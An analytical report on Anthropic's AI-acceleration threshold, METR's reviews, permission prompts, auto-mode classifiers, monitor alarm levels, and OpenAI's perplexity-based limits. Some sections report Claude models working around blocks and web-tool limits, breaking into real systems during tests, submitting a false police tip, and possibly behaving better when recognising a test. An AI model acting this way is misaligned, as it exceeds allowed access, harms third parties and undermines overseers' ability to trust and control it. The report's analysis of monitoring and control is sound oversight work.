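| July 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace with more acceleration likely | Rose, and the second route moved from one model to the company's pace |

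### What it takes to double the pace

AI progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate means squaring a year's growth. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling researchers' productivity would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Suppose progress depends equally on both, so that its rate is the square root of the product of research work and computing power. Doubling the work with the same computing power then makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require four times as much work.

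If the threshold had concerned productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it by the middle of 2026, according to an estimate by Kwa (2026). Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That is uncertain now that Claude writes over 80% of the merged code, a figure from Anthropic that Tom's Hardware reported.

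Anthropic also changed the baseline. In February it compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. Since July it has also had to compare progress with the fastest pace it has sustained without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. On Epoch AI's index, twice the pace before April 2024 is about 17 points a year, and twice the faster pace since then is 31. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but the choice of baseline may nearly double the threshold.

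### Saturated tests and a staff survey

While AI R&D-4 was in force, Anthropic had to judge whether each new model could do an entry-level researcher's job. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most of its autonomy tests were saturated, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic turned to surveying its staff, asking them, among other things, whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an employee at grade L4.

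METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 20 people reply and all say no. Even if they are a random sample, up to 14% of the staff could still think the answer is yes, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 had left the question blank but would have said yes, that figure rises to 22%. Counting answers may also be the wrong approach, since the few people who have learned to get the most out of a model could be the only ones who are right about it.

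METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

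Anthropic had expected some of this. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, instead of relying only on its judgment that the model was below AI R&D-4. That was a sensible response to a threshold it could no longer measure well. On 10 February 2026, it published the report for Opus 4.6 and wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

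### The August 2026 risk report

By August, Anthropic was estimating how much faster the whole company was progressing. Its leading indicators suggested that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining it.

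The company concluded that it had not met the threshold but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. It also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unreleased models matter here because a company can use them for its own research long before outsiders see them.

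The unredacted report was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures for one leading indicator.

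METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than a factor of 2", which describes 1.2 as accurately as 1.97. If the estimate of 1.97 was equally likely to be too high or too low, there was almost an even chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high lowers that chance, but probably not by enough to justify the public wording.

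METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

### METR's measurement of the speed-up

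METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, conducting about 15 interviews and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

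When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. A factor of 1.9 is close to two years of progress in one. But Anthropic also has to compare its pace with the one it would expect without much help from AI, and that pace may have risen as well. If other causes account for 20% of the extra 0.9, then:

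pace without AI: 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

pace needed to double it: 2 × 1.18 = 2.36

METR's interval contains both 2 and 2.36, so the measurement cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold on either reading. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not part of the investigation, read the report and the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

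Estimates had been rising for weeks. In its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. METR's figure was higher because it included recent internal models. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old pace.

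Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because publishing a way to speed up AI research would spread the danger, but it also means the evidence is most likely to stay secret when AI really is speeding up research.

### Three versions of the share prospectus

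Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared what the three versions told investors about acceleration:

| Filing date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
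| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

In the last version, Anthropic made clear that it had not based the decision on observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

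The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. This is compatible with the prospectus, which was about the company's pace rather than a single model. But someone who read only the card, where people usually look for safety findings, would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

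Securities law may explain why investors heard first. People who buy shares can sue a company for leaving an important fact out of its prospectus, which gives the company a stronger reason to be candid than a largely voluntary safety policy does.

### Why Anthropic relied on a forecast

Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score measures a finished model, so it appears only after the research that produced the model is over.

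Suppose capability on some index normally rises by 15 points a year, and the pace then doubles to 30. Individual models score a few points above or below any trend, so analysts wait until the best score is 6 points above the old trend before they conclude that progress has accelerated. The gap grows by 15 points a year, so this takes about five months. If another three months pass between the research and the first test of the resulting model, the company recognises the change after about eight months. By then it has made about 16 months of progress at the old pace.

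A company that waited for proof would therefore apply its safeguards late, and the delay would matter more the faster progress became. Anthropic's July wording allows for this by counting progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. The 2 November filing, in which Anthropic admitted that it had previously missed an acceleration, supports that choice.

The drawback is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. The company did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not describe them because of the redactions. A company can also skew a forecast in either direction. Some investors might welcome the news that Anthropic's research is about to speed up, even though declaring the threshold met looks like an admission against the company's interest. In *Anthropic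 Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the original filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### What the crossing obliges Anthropic to do

The policy lists what Anthropic will do at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems
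- assess Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings
- improve its own search for jailbreaks until it finds more than the participants in its public bug bounty programmes do together
- publish risk reports covering all of this, with review by at least one independent expert

Some of this work began long before the threshold was crossed. For example, Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. The second item addresses a danger the company described to investors, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work.

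The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor its own insiders, including its chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Since AI may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, the developer should also consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence.

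The forecast creates a gap in the rules on outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined in the policy as one that crosses this threshold. But Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any model that crosses it, so the rule, read literally, might not apply until a later model crosses it. Anthropic separately promises in the policy to obtain outside review once the threshold is met. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

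Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop. In an appendix, however, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

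Neither situation is likely to arise soon. OpenAI's best model roughly ties with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence of a long lead. Strong evidence about every competitor's safety would also be difficult to get. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause anyway. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do this unless the rest of the industry does too.

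### The dropped commitment to pause

Before February 2026, crossing the threshold would have put more pressure on Anthropic to stop. The company had described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

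The commitment was always weaker than it sounded. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, according to GovAI. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

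Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and acknowledged that moving away from the implied promise to pause was its biggest change. He and Anthropic argued that a lone pause would let less careful companies set the pace, and they also gave practical reasons. The ASL-3 protections had taken great effort, and Karnofsky thought no one could currently reach the highest level of security on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. He also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely, so the company could not count on a law to hold its competitors to the same standard.

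Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since a declaration could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet whenever:

cost of declaring > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If a pause would cost $10 billion and exposure would cost $20 billion, such a company would stay silent unless it saw at least a 50% chance of getting caught. If declaring cost only $1 billion, it would speak up at a 5% chance. When the evidence is ambiguous, people can stay silent without lying, because they can keep finding reasons to doubt it.

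The events of November fit this argument, since Anthropic declared that the threshold had been crossed sooner than it had to, while the evidence was still uncertain. It seems very unlikely that the company would have done so that month if the declaration had meant halting its research. But the approaching share sale may have influenced the decision as much as the new policy did. If little changes after a declaration, it is more useful as a warning than as a safeguard.

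GovAI's researchers reacted badly to version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal that could have pushed others to act, and that a report admitting high risk and justifying going ahead would not have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the new risk reports. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose.

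GovAI still wanted more firm promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic releases very capable models. It also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. METR's reviews have since reduced that problem, though Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

### Whether Anthropic moved the limits as they came near

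Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they felt it had let them believe a conditional promise was binding. Critics also say the company moves its limits when its models get close to them, and the timing of two changes gives this some support. Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after writing that it was getting harder to rule out. It narrowed the threshold again on 8 July 2026, and its private estimate for a date one week later put its speed-up at just below a factor of two.

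The company can fairly reply that it published every change with an explanation, kept its existing safeguards in February, and eventually declared the threshold met instead of rewording it again. People also tend to find out what a vague limit means only when a real case approaches it. For example, models can now do the two-to-eight-hour tasks of 2023, and few people think that this alone makes them catastrophic.

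The direction of the changes is harder to explain. Four of the five raised the threshold in some way, and none clearly lowered it. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, all four would be rises only one time in sixteen. But this is only modest evidence for the critics, because a company that deliberately set its first limits low would mostly raise them later, and Anthropic had already admitted that its first threshold was a stopgap.

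The July change is a reasonable clarification, but it could also exempt something dangerous. Under the change, AI that makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been does not meet the threshold if the overall pace stays constant or slows. Suppose that new ideas became harder to find and progress without AI fell by half, but AI doubled it back to its old rate. The overall pace would be unchanged, and Anthropic argues that it might well stay that way instead of running out of control. But AI would be responsible for half the company's progress, and staff could lose track of how their models were built just as easily as if progress were speeding up. Anthropic would have to rely on its separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned models to catch that danger.

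## Approval rules and alarm levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or command line. Developers restrict agents with output envelopes, which are limits on a single action or task. For example, they might let an agent edit files but make it ask before running a command. They might also block certain websites, stop the agent after an hour or after it has spent $20, and have a second program raise an alarm when an action looks dangerous.

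Some of these limits loosen as agents get faster or cheaper. A cap on running time limits an agent's work only indirectly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 2.5 times as quickly, and notes that agents can also split a job among helpers working in parallel. With four helpers in fast mode, an agent could do up to ten times as much in the same hour. A spending cap loosens in the same way when prices fall. Limiting the number of actions works better. In an example from Willison's *Claude API* (2025), a developer allows Claude to fetch five web pages. But a better agent may also get more done with five pages.

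### Why people stopped reading permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

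An experiment by Anthropic suggests that people do approve agents' actions carelessly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

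These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Real users may do better than 13.6%, but they probably pay less attention as a session goes on.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had already written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules had practically the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

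The approval rule was too restrictive because it interrupted people for commands that were nearly always safe. These interruptions also made it too loose, since people who had approved 50 safe commands were likely to approve a dangerous one. Better agents make the problem worse because reviewers have more actions to check and fewer mistakes to find.

### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. It divided the work into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

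| Measure | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions | About 9% for experienced users |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |

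The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model, and then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic took the smooth growth as a sign that users were gradually coming to trust the agent and trying harder tasks, and that models could already work more independently than people let them.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically about a dangerous action, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of how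 many dangerous actions people catch.

People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 0.8% of all actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

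Anthropic argued from these findings that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its later experiment supports the argument.

### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that only read files go ahead without a check, and a classifier decides whether to allow riskier ones. The classifier considers the user's request and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature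 in OpenAI's Codex, called Auto-review, in which a separate agent makes the final decision.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
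|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of a million harmless actions, the fast filter alone would block 85,000 and the full system would block 4,000. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers to cut false alarms by about 95%. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of the code on their own computer, and the agent might start deleting copies that colleagues share. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, but the classifier can still interpret a vague request too broadly.

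In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so asking them as well would have raised the total to 89.6%. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

The miss rate depends heavily on which cases the testers choose. It was 11% for the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment and 17% for Anthropic's real cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, measured 12% on synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test on ambiguous cases. These figures could all be accurate, but none gives the rate for a particular user's work.

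Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Auto mode still contains fixed limits. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions:

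20 ÷ 0.004 = 5,000

Few sessions are that long today, but the limit of 20 will become too restrictive if agents work for days at a time and the error rate stays the same. The limit of three in a row should remain practical for longer, because three independent false alarms would rarely occur in a row, however long the session is.

### Why more actions lead to more missed cases

Companies also use monitors that give each action a score for how suspicious it looks. If the score passes a set value, the alarm level, somebody has to review the action. The number of reviews depends on how much the agents do:

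false alarms = harmless actions × false-alarm rate

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers then have 1,000 false alarms to check each day. If the agents take ten million actions a day, reviewers have 10,000 to check. To keep the number at 1,000, the company has to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. With the same monitor, it can do this only by raising the alarm level, which lets more of the dangerous actions pass.

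How many more depends on how far apart the scores of harmless and dangerous actions are. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages four standard deviations apart. An alarm level that flags 0.1% of harmless actions then catches 82% of dangerous ones, and a level that flags 0.01% catches 61%. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, this is the result:

| Each day | 1 million actions | 10 million, same alarm level | 10 million, higher alarm level |
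|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 8 | 82 | 61 |
| Missed | 2 | 18 | 39 |

The company employs the same number of reviewers as before but misses about 20 times as many dangerous actions. Even if the agents improved until only one action in a million was dangerous, the company would miss about four dangerous actions a day instead of two. A better monitor could prevent this, but in this example the averages would have to be 4.6 standard deviations apart instead of 4 for it to catch 82% again at the lower false-alarm rate. Newer models are generally harder to monitor, so the gap could shrink instead.

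One Anthropic scan flagged more records than people could feasibly review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity in 2026 for signs of internet access. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Reviewing these at five minutes each would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them.

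Anthropic was looking for cases like the three it had disclosed in July, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Its earlier search of about 141,000 records had left out a set containing a fourth case, from January, so the alarm level had no effect on whether that search found it. The much wider search found those four cases again and no others as serious.

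Some alarms stop the agent before anyone reviews the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts only one test, so Anthropic can set a low alarm level there. The same response would be much more disruptive for a customer whose agent had been working for six hours.

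### The October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

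In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them almost 12 weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

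Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. A rule that blocks one action is safe only if the agent then stops or chooses something harmless. Better agents can find more alternatives, so such a rule can become too loose without anyone changing it. Anthropic also wants some persistence. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude is told to look for a safer way to do the job without evading the block, and it has to judge which alternatives would count as evasion.

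Greater ability is only part of the explanation, though. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and submitting a form took no special skill. The task encouraged the model to act on live pages, and nothing stopped it before it reached one where a made-up answer could do harm.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. In the meantime, it went back to a much blunter limit and removed web access from all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Like the fixed limits on how sharply an automated car may steer, this ban applies however good the software is. It also makes the tests less realistic, because they no longer cover how Claude behaves on live websites, and it doesn't restrict the agents that customers send there.

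Even a simple rule, such as a ban on internet access, needs someone to check that it works. In all four of the earlier break-ins, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on.

### Whether fixed or adaptive rules are easier to trust

Critics say that fixed approval rules train users to click "yes" and that adaptive rules are hard for outsiders to audit. The evidence for the first objection is strong. The second is also right, but fixed prompts are harder to audit than they seem. An auditor could confirm that Claude Code had shown a prompt and that a person had approved it, but in Anthropic's experiment, those records would have shown human approval for 86% of the dangerous commands.

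Auto mode comes with a written list of more than 20 kinds of action to block by default, which users can read and edit. But they cannot predict how the classifier will apply a rule to a vague request, and its decisions may change when Anthropic updates the underlying model.

Testing for such changes takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update raised the miss rate from 10% to 15%, an auditor would need about 700 dangerous actions from real sessions with each version. Anthropic's published test included only 52 such actions. Synthetic cases are easy to produce in large numbers, but the classifier missed only 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks, a third of its miss rate on real cases.

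The agent and the classifier may also make the same mistakes. When Anthropic described the system, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was checking another. On Ariane 5, the backup guidance unit did not help because it was identical to the one that failed. The errors about consent look somewhat similar. An agent oversteps when it assumes the user would agree, and the classifier often misses the action because it assumes the same thing. Using a model from another company might make shared errors less likely, but nobody has published a test of this for auto mode.

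The classifier is the better choice for routine coding, because the careful human review it is supposed to replace rarely happens. Fixed rules still make sense for a few actions that are rare and very harmful. Anthropic keeps some fixed rules that the classifier is designed never to waive, such as a ban on sending secrets outside the user's systems. The company also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

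People may do that job better with fewer decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. They may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, but they are at least reading them.

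## Who should revise AI thresholds

Most AI companies set, interpret and change the thresholds that restrict them. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that competing developers would share, and Anthropic replied that OpenAI had picked the wrong measure. The two companies agree that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but neither has settled who would decide when to move a limit.

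### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token, or piece of text, in a vast collection of documents. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options.

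Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. In his view, pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, and later methods mostly harness it. He published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code, and linked certain levels to new abilities, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report:

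| Loss on OpenAI's code | What models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason effectively in writing |
| Below 0.8 | Advanced cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they reached a safety milestone, such as developing a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would also agree on how to test models and check each other's safety claims.

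On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

A limit set relative to human ability needs a definition of human ability. If that definition includes what people can do with AI tools, each better model will raise the limit for the next one.

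Stanciuc noted that Pachocki gave no number or start date for the first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not give them either, and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The missing number is urgent if loss keeps falling as fast as it has since February. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months:

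(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 = 0.2 years

The rate may well slow, since OpenAI could have been catching up on neglected pretraining work. But developers could easily enter the range that worries Pachocki before they have agreed on a limit, let alone built the monitoring tools.

### Kaplan's objections to a cap on loss

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

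Loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. To show how large that gain can be, Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
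| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

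Developers could also easily make their loss look worse. They normally reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and a developer close to a limit could change that schedule. It could also train the model partly on a different objective, or leave a mismatch between the format of its training data and that of the test text. None of this has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. But a company that wanted to look weaker on an index of finished models would have to make a worse product or lie about its results.

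Kaplan's last objection is that developers under a cap could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and give it much more reinforcement learning, or even move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores in ways nobody intended.

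His evidence for this is limited. Anthropic gave four models similar later training, and the larger ones behaved better in its automated alignment tests. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But as Kaplan acknowledged, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better only because it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't cover the case he worries about, in which a small model gets far more reinforcement learning than a large one.

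OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but points out that the models used as monitors improve with pretraining too. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so it is hard to know whether a cap on loss would make AI safer or more dangerous overall.

### Loss as one measure among several

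Loss has some advantages over the tests developers use now. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as quickly as most benchmarks, and is available before the riskier reinforcement learning stage. A model that has only been pretrained also seems less likely to underperform on purpose, which some finished models do when they recognise a test.

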